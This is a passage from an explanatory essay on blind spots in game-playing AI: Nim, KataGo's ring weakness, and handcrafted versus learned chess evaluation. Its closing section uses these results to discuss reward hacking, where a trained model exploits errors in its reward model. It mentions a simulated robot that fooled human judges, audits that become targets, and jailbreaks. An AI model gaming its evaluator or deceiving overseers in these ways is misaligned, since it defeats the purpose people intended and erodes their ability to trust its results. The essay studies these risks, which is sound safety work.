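  4 = 1 0 0
  5 = 1 0 1
```

The first and last columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column contains only one. A player wins by making every column even. The only way to do this here is to take two counters from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5. Any reply makes at least one column odd, and the player can then make them all even again. If the opponent takes one counter from the heap of 5, for example, the player takes the heap of 1. This leaves two heaps of 4, and from then on the player can copy each of the opponent's moves in the other heap.

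The rule depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even), which neural networks have trouble learning. A partial count doesn't help predict the winner. Suppose there are ten heaps, each holding one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the total is odd. Someone who can see nine of the heaps still has only a 50% chance of guessing the winner, whereas a Go player who can see nine-tenths of the board can usually make a good guess.

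In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With five heaps, its value network learned to identify the winner in about 90% of positions. Its accuracy was just over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing.

Search didn't always correct the errors even with five heaps. In a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. The percentages that Zhou and Riis report imply that the program tried the winning move only about nine times in about 4.2 million simulations. The entire five-heap game has just 3,840 positions, about a thousandth of the number of simulations, so a program could have found the winning move by examining every position.

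To test whether parity was the cause, Zhou and Riis first replaced the networks with tables that store a separate answer for every position. With five heaps, the table's policy was about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the policy network. The table's value estimates were about as accurate as the value network's, so this test supports their explanation for the policy but not for the value. They didn't report the same test with seven heaps, where the value network failed completely.

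The researchers also changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the networks learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training program worked, but it is weak evidence about parity because the new game is so much easier.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly from every legal position. Suppose a Nim game starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. A program can become champion by learning only to take the heap of 2 on its first move, because it then wins whatever either player does. KataGo is far from perfect even from an empty board, but the distinction helps explain how a program can beat nearly everyone and still fail when an opponent leads it into an unfamiliar position.

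Zhou and Riis found traces of the same problem in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In a chess position they built to work like a small game of Nim, the policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%. The value network identified the winning move, and the search corrected the choice almost at once. But in a position from one of its games against another engine, Leela examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves.

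A change to the input may make Nim easier to learn. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a page about Riis's later work, a network that sees only the current heaps stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn how to respond to the change. In the three-heap example, the player has left 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. Only the last column is now odd, so the player can look for a move that makes it even again. This shortcut works only if all the columns were even before the opponent moved, so it would help a champion more than an expert.

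### Which weaknesses can an opponent use?

A misjudged position matters most in play if an opponent can bring it about and the program can't correct its mistake by searching. The weaknesses differ on both points:

| Weakness | Is it systematic? | Does search correct it? | Can an opponent bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders, without KataGo's special input | Yes | Often, but at a high cost | Yes |
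| Liberties of very large groups | Only in some positions | Probably, if it tries the capture | Sometimes |
| Rare opening variations | Yes, in particular variations | Not reliably | Yes, if the program plays along |
| Mirror play | No | Often, by finding a move that breaks the symmetry | Yes |
| Hand-built columns | Yes, in that position | Unknown | Probably not |
| Extra meaningless stones | Partly, through the move history | Partly | Mostly not |
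| Half-point endgames | In some types of endgame | Not reliably | Only by keeping the game very close |
| Sacrifices under the stones | Probably, where the pattern is rare | Yes, in the problems studied | Unknown |
| Nim with many heaps | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, through ordinary play |

Among the Go weaknesses, ladders are the most similar to rings because they are common, an opponent can start one deliberately, and misreading one can lose the game. The gift attack also works in real games, but moderate search largely stops it.

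Ladders were easier to repair because a short program can follow the single line of play and determine who wins. Ordinary code can count a ring's liberties just as easily, but the ring's survival also depends on its eyes, the group inside it, and whether the stones around it can escape or make a capture of their own. A full solution would therefore have to read much of the surrounding fight.

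## How did handcrafted engines fail, and what is different?

Before programs learned to judge positions, programmers wrote the scoring rules. These handcrafted engines had serious weaknesses, and people won games by exploiting them. Most of the evidence comes from chess, where handcrafted evaluation became strong enough to beat any human, which it never came close to doing in Go.

### Scoring a chess position by rules

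A handcrafted evaluation measures features of a position, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The largest part is usually material, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Here is an invented example from White's side:

| Feature | White compared with Black | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | One pawn fewer | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Legal moves | Nine more | 0.05 | +0.45 |
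| Passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop | One more | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Doubled pawns, two on the same file | One more pair | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Gaps in the pawns around the king | One fewer | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | | | +0.05 |

By this formula, White's better position just makes up for the missing pawn. Stockfish, a free chess engine stronger than any human, long used a much larger formula of this kind. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, experts wrote the chess concepts into the formula, and the project tuned them by playing test games.

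The engine applies the formula to the positions where its search ends. In the simplest version, it plays out every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one player), and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. If one White move allows replies worth +0.4 and −3, that move is worth −3. A move whose replies are worth +0.1 and 0 is worth 0, so White prefers it. A single strong reply can lower a move's value in this search, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages its results.

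According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, finding a checkmate in five moves takes a search of nine half-moves, and a search of every move gets stuck at a depth of about eight to ten. Modern engines go deeper by skipping moves that look bad. In very deep searches, Stockfish 15.1 examined an average of about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each half-move. It therefore sometimes missed short checkmates that an exhaustive search would have found. That version already used a neural network, so handcrafted evaluation can't be the only source of such errors.

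### Life and death by written rules

Counting material works poorly in Go, where a large group of stones may be worth nothing because it is dead. Programs written before 2006 therefore tried to work out which groups were alive. A typical program used rules and stored patterns to pick a few moves near a group, searched them, and recorded whether the group survived.

If those rules left out the one move that kills a group, the program recorded the group as alive and counted its territory accordingly. Much as in KataGo's error with rings, one wrong judgment about a group spoiled the estimate for the whole board. Trying more moves reduced the risk but slowed the program down.

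Handcrafted engines handled many specific situations well but played the whole game badly, and faster computers barely helped. Go Intellect, which won the World Computer Go Championship in 1994, lost all three games against youth players despite receiving a 15-stone handicap. By 1998, very strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win. Players who knew a program's weaknesses did best.

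Those handicaps are far larger than the nine stones Pelrine gave a KataGo bot, but they are less surprising. In 2003, programs still ranked only around 15 to 20 kyu on one Go server, so a strong player was better than them at nearly everything. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and programs that relied mainly on handwritten rules soon fell behind.

### Pushing a loss past the horizon

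A fixed-depth search doesn't examine anything beyond its last half-move. Hans Berliner, a computer-chess researcher, named the resulting mistakes the horizon effect in 1973. In the most familiar form, a program delays a loss until it falls outside the search, then evaluates the position as if the loss had been prevented.

Suppose a program searches four half-moves and has a trapped bishop. The opponent needs one move to attack the bishop and another to capture it. The program also has some pawns that it can push to attack a rook, though the opponent can simply take each one. These are its two choices:

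| First move | What follows within the search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet move | The opponent attacks the bishop, the program makes another quiet move, and the opponent captures the bishop | −3 |
| A pawn attacks the rook | The opponent takes the pawn, the program makes a quiet move, and the opponent attacks the bishop | −1 |

The program gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice, now between −4 and −2, and gives up another. After giving up three pawns, it has no more threats and loses the bishop anyway, for a total loss of six points instead of three.

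Berliner also described the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a gain as soon as the search finds one, although waiting would have brought a larger gain.

Quiescence search reduces the problem by not stopping in the middle of an exchange. If the last half-move of a search is a queen taking a protected knight, the formula counts a gain of 3. A quiescence search continues with captures only, finds that the opponent can take the queen, and corrects the score to 3 − 9 = −6. Some versions also examine checks. Because captures are sometimes bad, the player to move may decline them all and accept the formula's score.

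Because of that option to decline, quiescence search doesn't save the pawns in the example. After four half-moves it is the program's turn, so it declines to capture anything and the score stays at −1. If the search goes one half-move deeper, it ends on the opponent's turn and finds the capture of the bishop. But the program can then hide that loss by giving up two pawns, since −2 is better than −3. At nine half-moves, hiding the loss would require giving up four pawns, so the program would finally give up the bishop instead.

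Searching deeper works here because the formula counts every lost pawn correctly, so longer delays lower the score further. KataGo's search can't rely on similarly accurate scores against the ring attack, because the value network misjudges nearly every position before the capture.

### Fortresses and blocked positions

Quiescence search also can't help when there is nothing to capture. A fortress is a defensive setup that the side with more material can't break. In a standard example, White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone black king. If the bishop can't control the corner square where the pawn would become a queen, and the black king reaches that corner, the game is a draw, even though the simple formula gives White +4.

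A search won't correct this score unless it reaches the end of the game. White can move back and forth for dozens of moves without losing anything, and the formula gives +4 every time. A programmer can correct the score by adding a rule that scores this ending as 0. The rule covers every position with those pieces in that arrangement but doesn't help with a fortress made of blocked pawns or a well-placed rook.

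Learned evaluation didn't solve the problem of fortresses. When the Stockfish team released version 18 in 2026, it announced that the engine evaluated fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but the previous major version had already used only neural networks for evaluation. The team credited the search, which now adjusts the network's scores using patterns it finds. This can correct a learned evaluation without retraining it. The announcement gives no measurements for fortresses.

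### How people beat strong chess engines

The usual recipe was to block the position with pawns, avoid tactics, and prepare a slow attack whose results lay beyond the engine's search. Garry Kasparov used it against X3D Fritz, a German program, in New York on 16 November 2003. He had lost the previous game of their four-game match through a one-move blunder. This is the position after his ninth move, with White's pieces in capital letters:

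```
 8  r . b q k b . r
 7  . p . n . p p p
 6  . . p . . n . .
 5  p P P p p . . .
 4  Q . . P . . . .
 3  . . N . P N . .
 2  P . . . . P P P
 1  R . B . K B . R
    a b c d e f g h
```

Kasparov had begun to close the position on move 6 by pushing his c-pawn to c5. In *Kasparov,G (2830)*, Mueller suggests that Fritz may already have made the losing move on move 7, when it advanced its a-pawn to a5, where the pawn became weak. He thinks Fritz didn't understand the closed position at all. He also points out that taking the pawn on e5 on move 9 would have let Fritz start the kind of tactical fight it played well.

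Kasparov was winning after 16 moves, according to Dawn's *Kasparov outwits computer* (2003). He won a pawn and built a wall of pawns that left Fritz with little to do, and its programmers resigned on move 45. ChessBase, which publishes Fritz, reported that the program never found its only useful plan, an attack with its kingside pawns. If such an attack takes 15 moves to show results, an engine has to search 30 half-moves ahead to find it, unless its evaluation formula already rewards the early steps.

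The recipe wasn't reliable. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the match ended with one win each and two draws, and praised the computer's calculation and accurate defense. In his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov had tried unusual openings to take the machine away from its stored moves, but this backfired because it also took him away from his normal style.

In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best online players at fast chess, beat the leading engine Rybka in a game with three minutes per side. According to SamCopeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura closed the position and twice let Rybka win a rook for a lesser piece. Rybka then took too many risks to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

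Two such trades are worth about 4 points, so the formula might score the blocked position at +4. Once the search is deep enough to reach the draw, waiting is worth 0. The engine will then choose a pawn move that it scores at +3, even if the move opens the position and loses. This probably explains Rybka's play, but I can't be certain because Copeland's summary doesn't give the engine's scores.

### Why Stockfish dropped its handcrafted evaluation

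Stockfish's developers added a neural network on 6 August 2020. They call it an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, because the engine needs to recalculate only part of it after a typical chess move. This makes it fast enough for the engine's existing search on an ordinary processor. The network learned from an engine's scores for millions of positions, each searched to moderate depth.

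In a test of 60,000 games, Stockfish with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest against Stockfish with the handcrafted formula, an advantage of about 93 Elo points. The network became the default in version 12 that September. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish still used the formula when one side was far ahead in material and used the network when material was fairly even, which added about 20 points because the formula was faster.

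The developers removed the formula in the summer of 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to a passage from the project's wiki in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a post on the chess site Lichess.

Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains why the developers dropped the handcrafted formula. It made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code but added only about two Elo points. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 points. The developers had also hoped the formula would give them ideas for improving the network or the search, but it hadn't. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it. A small second network now quickly scores positions where one side is clearly winning.

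Robustness was not a factor in the decision to remove Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one contributor objected that the formula was more useful to human players because they could match its terms to ideas in strategy books. Another, syzygy, replied that handcrafted evaluation had never produced human-like play. Both points can be true, because an engine may add up familiar features and still choose moves that no person would consider.

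### Testing both evaluations for consistency

Stockfish could run with either a handcrafted or a learned evaluation, so comparing its two versions is fairer than comparing a chess engine with a Go program. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested both versions and Leela Chess Zero in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Nobody knows the correct score for most chess positions, so they looked for pairs of positions that should have the same score.

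If the players exchange all their pieces and the board is mirrored to match, the player to move has the same chances as before. The score also shouldn't change after a forced move (the only legal one), or when a board with no pawns or castling rights is rotated or reflected. The last check compared the scores before and after the engine's own recommended move.

The researchers first gave each version of Stockfish enough search to play as well as Leela with 400 visits. The network needed to examine about 81,000 positions per move, and the formula about 4.1 million, although another passage in the paper gives the formula's figure as 1.4 million. They then ran the formula again with only 81,000. The table shows how often the two scores in a pair differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win:

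| Check | Network, 81,000 positions | Formula, equal strength | Formula, 81,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Exchanged sides | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

At equal strength, the formula was more consistent than the network. With the same amount of search, it was about as inconsistent as the network on two checks and clearly less consistent on the others. Its advantage at equal strength therefore seems to come from its larger search, though Fluri and colleagues claim only slight evidence for this.

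Leela's scores differed by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on every check. The two engines' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish gives a full 1 or −1 to positions it evaluates as practically decided, while Leela gives those scores only to forced wins and losses. This exaggerates the differences between Stockfish's scores.

Leela still made some large errors. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after the rook move it had recommended. Eight times as much search reduced this kind of inconsistency only by a factor of about three to seven. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they used a genetic algorithm to look for inconsistently scored positions as when they sampled positions at random.

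These tests don't measure blind spots like the one for rings. An evaluator that scored every position as 0 would pass them all, and KataGo would probably misjudge a ring and its mirror image in the same way.

### Point by point

Researchers measured KataGo's errors in thousands of games, whereas much of what we know about handcrafted chess engines comes from individual games or follows from their design.

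| Question | Handcrafted evaluation | Learned evaluation in Go | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a programmer trace the error to a rule? | Yes, if the error is in the formula | No, only to parts of the network that may be involved | Design of the formula; measurements inside KataGo |
| Can someone patch it without retraining? | Yes | Sometimes, if a short rule describes the mistake | Design of the formula; tests of KataGo's passing patch |
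| Does the repair cover the whole class? | Only the cases the rule describes | Not for rings so far | Reasoning from examples; measured for rings |
| Is the engine confidently wrong? | Probably, in some fortresses | Yes, often above 99% | Conjecture; measured for KataGo |
| Do independent engines share the flaw? | Probably, in blocked positions | Yes, for rings | A few games; tests of several programs |
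| Can a much weaker player force it? | Unknown for strong chess engines | Yes, for rings | Individual games; measured for KataGo |

Errors are easier to trace in a handcrafted formula than in a learned network, but fixing one can still cause others. If a programmer raises the penalty for blocked pawns to improve play in closed positions, the engine may start opening positions that it should keep closed. Hand-written patches to learned programs carry the same risk. For example, KataGo's passing patch forced the program to play losing moves in some positions.

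Fritz and Rybka, developed by different teams, both had trouble with blocked positions. This may have come as much from their searches as from their formulas, because both looked for the best line within a limited depth. Monte Carlo search, by contrast, tends to play well over the long term but miss narrow traps. The difference in search may therefore explain some of the contrast between the chess and Go failures.

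Learned chess engines may also come to share more errors. Stockfish 18's training methods can use more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, so Stockfish's network could learn Leela's mistakes along with its knowledge. This is conjecture, and Stockfish's different search might correct many of those mistakes.

The clearest difference is the winner's strength relative to the program. Mueller's notes list Kasparov at 2830 and X3D Fritz at 2807, so Kasparov could expect to score about 53% against it in ordinary play. His win doesn't show that a weaker player could have beaten it. The ring adversary plays like a novice, yet it beats a program thousands of Elo points stronger.

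But the adversary also played about a million training games against KataGo, far more than Kasparov or Nakamura could ever play against an engine. An adversary trained for that long against Stockfish's old formula might have found an equally simple trick that a weak player could copy, so the lack of a famous example is only weak evidence that handcrafted engines were safer.

A match between the ring adversary and GNU Go, which relies on handwritten rules and patterns, wouldn't settle the question either. GNU Go is better than the adversary in ordinary games, and the adversary trained only to beat KataGo. Replacing KataGo with GNU Go wouldn't be a sensible defense, since a moderately good amateur can beat GNU Go without any trick.

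## What do the Go results say about the robustness of learned objectives?

Developers often want an AI system to do something that nobody can define exactly, such as giving helpful answers. One solution is to train a network to score the system's work, then train the system to get high scores. These scores are a learned objective. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

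A reward model resembles KataGo's value network, since both score inputs unlike any in their training data. Researchers at FAR.AI, the nonprofit involved in the attacks on KataGo, argue that reward models can fail similarly.

### The argument from Go

The argument has four steps:

1. A learned evaluator is accurate on inputs similar to its training data.
2. An optimiser looks for whatever inputs serve its goal, similar or not. It can be an opponent, the evaluator's own search, or a system in training.
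3. If the evaluator is badly wrong about some inputs and the optimiser gains from those errors, it will tend to find them.
4. High average accuracy therefore doesn't make the evaluator's score a safe target.

The ring adversary is direct evidence for the third step. KataGo's search probably contributed too, because it favors moves that lead to positions the network rates highly. If the network overrates rings, KataGo will tend to build them.

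*Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* makes the general claim, "Just because a system is capable does not mean it is robust," and adds that a system trained on a flawed reward model may "capably pursue the wrong objective". Wang and colleagues make the narrower claim that "capabilities are not enough" and that robustness will take a dedicated effort.

Two computer scientists outside the team commented on the later defense experiments in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in July 2024. Stephen Casper of MIT called them "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as desired. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois was more cautious about what they mean for AI that surpasses people in general, and said the main lesson was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today".

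*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) makes the fullest argument from the Go results to learned objectives. Many plans for making AI systems safe use a "helper" network to train or check the main system. The essay gives subjective ratings of the risk that the main system will exploit its helper. It rates the risk as high when the helper is a reward model, because exploiting the model's errors raises the score that training maximises. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples, or when the helper only audits a finished system.

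If a system fails an audit, its developers will probably adjust the training and try again. Repeating this can turn the audit into a target, because each attempt is another chance to pass without fixing the problem. The essay compares this to a Go player on the team who needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring attack and win frequently against Leela Zero.

### Competence and aim

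The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and KataGo trains on that result, so its objective isn't learned. Only its estimate of who will win is learned. When KataGo loses a ring-shaped group, it has misjudged the position. This is a failure of competence, because nothing in its training rewarded it for losing. A language model that has learned to produce worthless answers because a reward model overrates them may be very good at getting high scores, but its learned objective rewards the wrong thing.

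*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behavior by AI systems, credits AlphaGo's inventive play to powerful optimisation of a well-specified goal. It warns that when the goal is only a rough proxy for what people want, the same inventiveness can produce reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal objective but defeats its purpose.

The difference makes the Go results more worrying in one respect. The final score corrects KataGo's errors whenever a training game reaches a position where they matter. If the adversary captures a ring, the stones come off the board, and a network that trains on the game learns that the ring was doomed. A reward model has no final score, so if it overrates an answer, the error remains until a person notices it, and that person may be mistaken too. The essay mentions a simulated robot that learned to fool human judges by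 only appearing to grasp an object. Blind spots persist in Go even though every game supplies the true result, so there is little reason to expect fewer of them where the truth is harder to obtain.

The Go results are limited evidence about learned objectives, because none of the published attacks trained a player to maximise KataGo's estimate. The adversary trained on real wins and losses, so its own objective was exact. Suppose instead that someone stopped each game at move 150 and rewarded the learner with the value network's estimate at that point. The learner might discover that closing a large ring raises the estimate above 99%, and deliberately build rings that are bound to be captured. KataGo's misjudgment would then have trained the learner to pursue the wrong goal. FAR.AI fears that reward models could cause the same problem.

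The essay also addresses the objection that incompetent systems are unlikely to be dangerous. According to the essay, most known attacks do work because a system misunderstands something, and an exploited helper probably won't cause a catastrophe itself. However, "the risk comes not from the AI systems that are being exploited" but from capable systems that learned the wrong aim from them.

### Optimising too hard

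An invented example shows how a reward model can be right almost all the time and still be a bad target to optimize. Suppose a language model writes several drafts and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Ordinary drafts are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One draft in 1,000 is gibberish with a quality of 0, but the reward model gives it a 2.

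| Drafts | Chance of picking gibberish | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at around 30 drafts and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Someone who saw only the scores would think 10,000 drafts worked best.

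The collapse depends on gibberish scoring higher than every honest draft. If the reward model gave gibberish 0.9 instead, it would be chosen at most about 0.4% of the time, however many drafts there were, because a good draft would usually score higher. The attacks on KataGo were different because the ring adversary, with its small network and little search, could hardly have won by playing better Go. A language model can often raise its score by writing better answers, so it will exploit an error only if doing so is easier or raises the score more.

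Such errors occur in practice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that reward models for language models gave high scores to gibberish even when developers had updated the reward models during training. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers become less like the original model's. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

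With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score/β)

In the example, β = 1 keeps gibberish to 0.4% of answers, but average quality rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. Gibberish makes up 43% of answers at β = 0.2 and 99.5% at β = 0.1. The penalty can therefore prevent a collapse, but here it also prevents much of the possible improvement.

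The optimisation method also matters. The essay cites a 2022 result by Gao and colleagues that picking the best of several drafts worked about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the original model. But picking from a large number of drafts takes too much computation.

Some errors are also harmless. In the essay's example, a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and by mistake 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the car would still avoid crashes.

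### Can human corrections keep up?

One commenter on the essay argued that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep giving feedback. If the language model finds an answer that the reward model overrates, people will mark it down, and the next reward model will be trained on the correction. The reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the language model currently produces. On this view, training with a weak reward model takes more human feedback but isn't unsafe.

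Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF in the discussion under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*. At worst, he wrote, the language model would move from one exploit to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He expected the method to work fine in practice with enough human data and careful tuning.

This concession matters because the Go experiments measured something different. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a defended network could withstand a new attacker once the network's training had stopped. In RLHF, developers can discard the reward model after training and release only the language model. It then doesn't matter if someone could still fool the reward model, as long as the training left the language model behaving well.

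Gleave still worried that the number of corrections people would need to supply might grow exponentially instead of linearly. Suppose misleading answers, like the rings in the earlier invented example, vary in four respects, with ten possibilities for each. A reward model that needed a correction for every combination would require 10,000, but one that learned each possibility separately would require about 40. KataGo's defended networks kept losing to new kinds of ring, which suggests a number closer to 10,000.

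His opponent replied that RLHF was commercially popular and had needed less data as models grew. The commenter also pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. That leaves no reward model for the language model to exploit, but it doesn't help when other AI systems have to supply the judgments.

Human correction is least reliable when people can't judge the answers, for example when a proof is too long to check. Some proposals use AI systems to help people evaluate such work, but Gleave expected those systems to have the same weakness. People could recognise KataGo's error with rings as soon as they saw a game, but they needed an adversary to find it. They could not count on spotting a similar error in a subject that nobody understands.

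One suggestion in the discussion of the essay was to return the language model to an earlier saved version whenever people correct the reward model, then repeat that part of the training. This would remove the behavior the language model had learned from the old error. The reward model would only have to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way, which is much easier than resisting every attack the first time. The method would require more training and more human feedback.

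### Is Go a fair test?

The adversary played about a million games against a network that never changed. An outside attacker may have a harder task against a company's model, because the company can limit access, look for suspicious use and release updates. A commenter under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* doubted that companies would notice an attack, since one attacker's queries could disappear among billions of words of ordinary use. A language model in training, however, has much the same access to its reward model as the adversary had to the Go network, because it receives a score for every answer it tries and the reward model may stay fixed until the next update.

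A second complaint, which was true in 2022, is that KataGo's developers had trained it to win ordinary games and never prepared it for this kind of opponent. In July 2023, another commenter called the attack "a curiosity at best" and predicted that new training would almost certainly solve it. But new adversaries kept beating networks that had trained on rings, even after nine rounds of attack and defense. The defensive training used relatively little computation, so the results don't show what a much larger effort could achieve.

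Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that defenses increased the compute needed for attacks, especially against deep search, but conclude that attackers still have the advantage. A learned objective is robust enough if finding an error in it takes more optimisation than the developer applies in training. The Go results can't show whether learned objectives for language models meet this standard, because GPU-days of attacking KataGo don't convert into steps of training a language model.

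FAR.AI's researchers respond to doubts about Go by arguing that a robust system should be unusually easy to build there. KataGo is strong, attackers can make only legal moves, and a player's whole purpose is to withstand an opponent, whereas most AI systems have many other purposes. Tseng and colleagues write that if robustness fails even in Go, "achieving robustness in more open-ended real-world applications will likely be even more ...".

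Even if an attacker can only play legal moves, there are far too many possible sequences for anyone to test completely. An attacker who makes 75 moves, with about 250 choices each time, has around 10^180 possible sequences, roughly the number of strings of 38 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. An attacker still has fewer options in Go than against a system that reads whole documents.

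KataGo's search is a better reason to take the results seriously. Wang and colleagues compare it to methods that make language models consider alternatives or criticise their own answers before replying. Such methods can improve robustness, and KataGo's search did help, but the adversary still won most games at ten million visits. The comparison is limited because KataGo's search relied on the same faulty network until it came close to the capture, whereas a language model that can run a program or check a calculation can get independent evidence much earlier.

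Go may also be unusually hard for a network to learn, because one stone can decide whether a group of 40 lives, so two nearly identical positions can have opposite winners. The quality of a written answer usually changes more gradually, which may make it easier to learn. Every superhuman program that lost to the ring attack also learned in broadly the same way as AlphaZero. The 2023 essay proposed testing programs for other games, including StarCraft and Stratego, partly because some of those programs learned by different methods.

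How much the Go results should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Gleave recalled that when he began the project, about half of its critics said he was very unlikely to find a weakness. The other half said that weaknesses obviously existed and demonstrating one was pointless. The results are strong evidence against the first group's view, while the second group learned mainly how simple the winning strategy could be.

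### Do larger models resist attacks better?

If robustness improved quickly as models grew, scaling alone might fix the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests measuring ordinary performance and performance under attack at many model sizes, then comparing how fast each improves. If performance under attack improved more slowly, the gap between the two would widen as models grew. The essay identified no quantitative law of this kind in 2023.

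The essay's evidence from image classifiers was mixed. Training classifiers on more data before the main task made them more robust. But with DiffPure, one of the best defenses of 2022, a classifier labelled 74% of ordinary images correctly and only 43% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The best undefended classifier scored 91% on ordinary images. Developers who want the highest ordinary accuracy therefore have a reason to omit such defenses, and the essay suggests that the most capable systems at any time may be especially vulnerable.

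Go offers little evidence that size alone would help. Larger convolutional KataGo networks didn't learn to resist the original adversary any faster than smaller ones. A commenter under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* thought this range of sizes might be far too small to matter. Go networks have around 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Using a theory of image classifiers, the commenter roughly calculated that removing most such weaknesses would take about 1,000 times as many. The commenter assumed that Go is about as hard as recognising images, so the estimate is little more than a guess. Gleave said the experiments had lowered his expectations of how much robustness improves with scale.

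Language models are the more relevant case. The essay cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which found that a language model remained exploitable after substantial adversarial training. More recently, AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, have become much harder to find. Everyday users are now far less likely to succeed in attacking models that companies host, although determined experts can still do so.

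This is real progress, and it is evidence against concluding from the Go results that defenses are futile. But it doesn't show that larger models are naturally more robust, because the companies also improved their safety measures over the same period. It also doesn't measure the risk to reward models. A company can deter most users by making jailbreaks difficult, but a language model in training receives scores for a vast number of answers and keeps moving towards whatever scores well.
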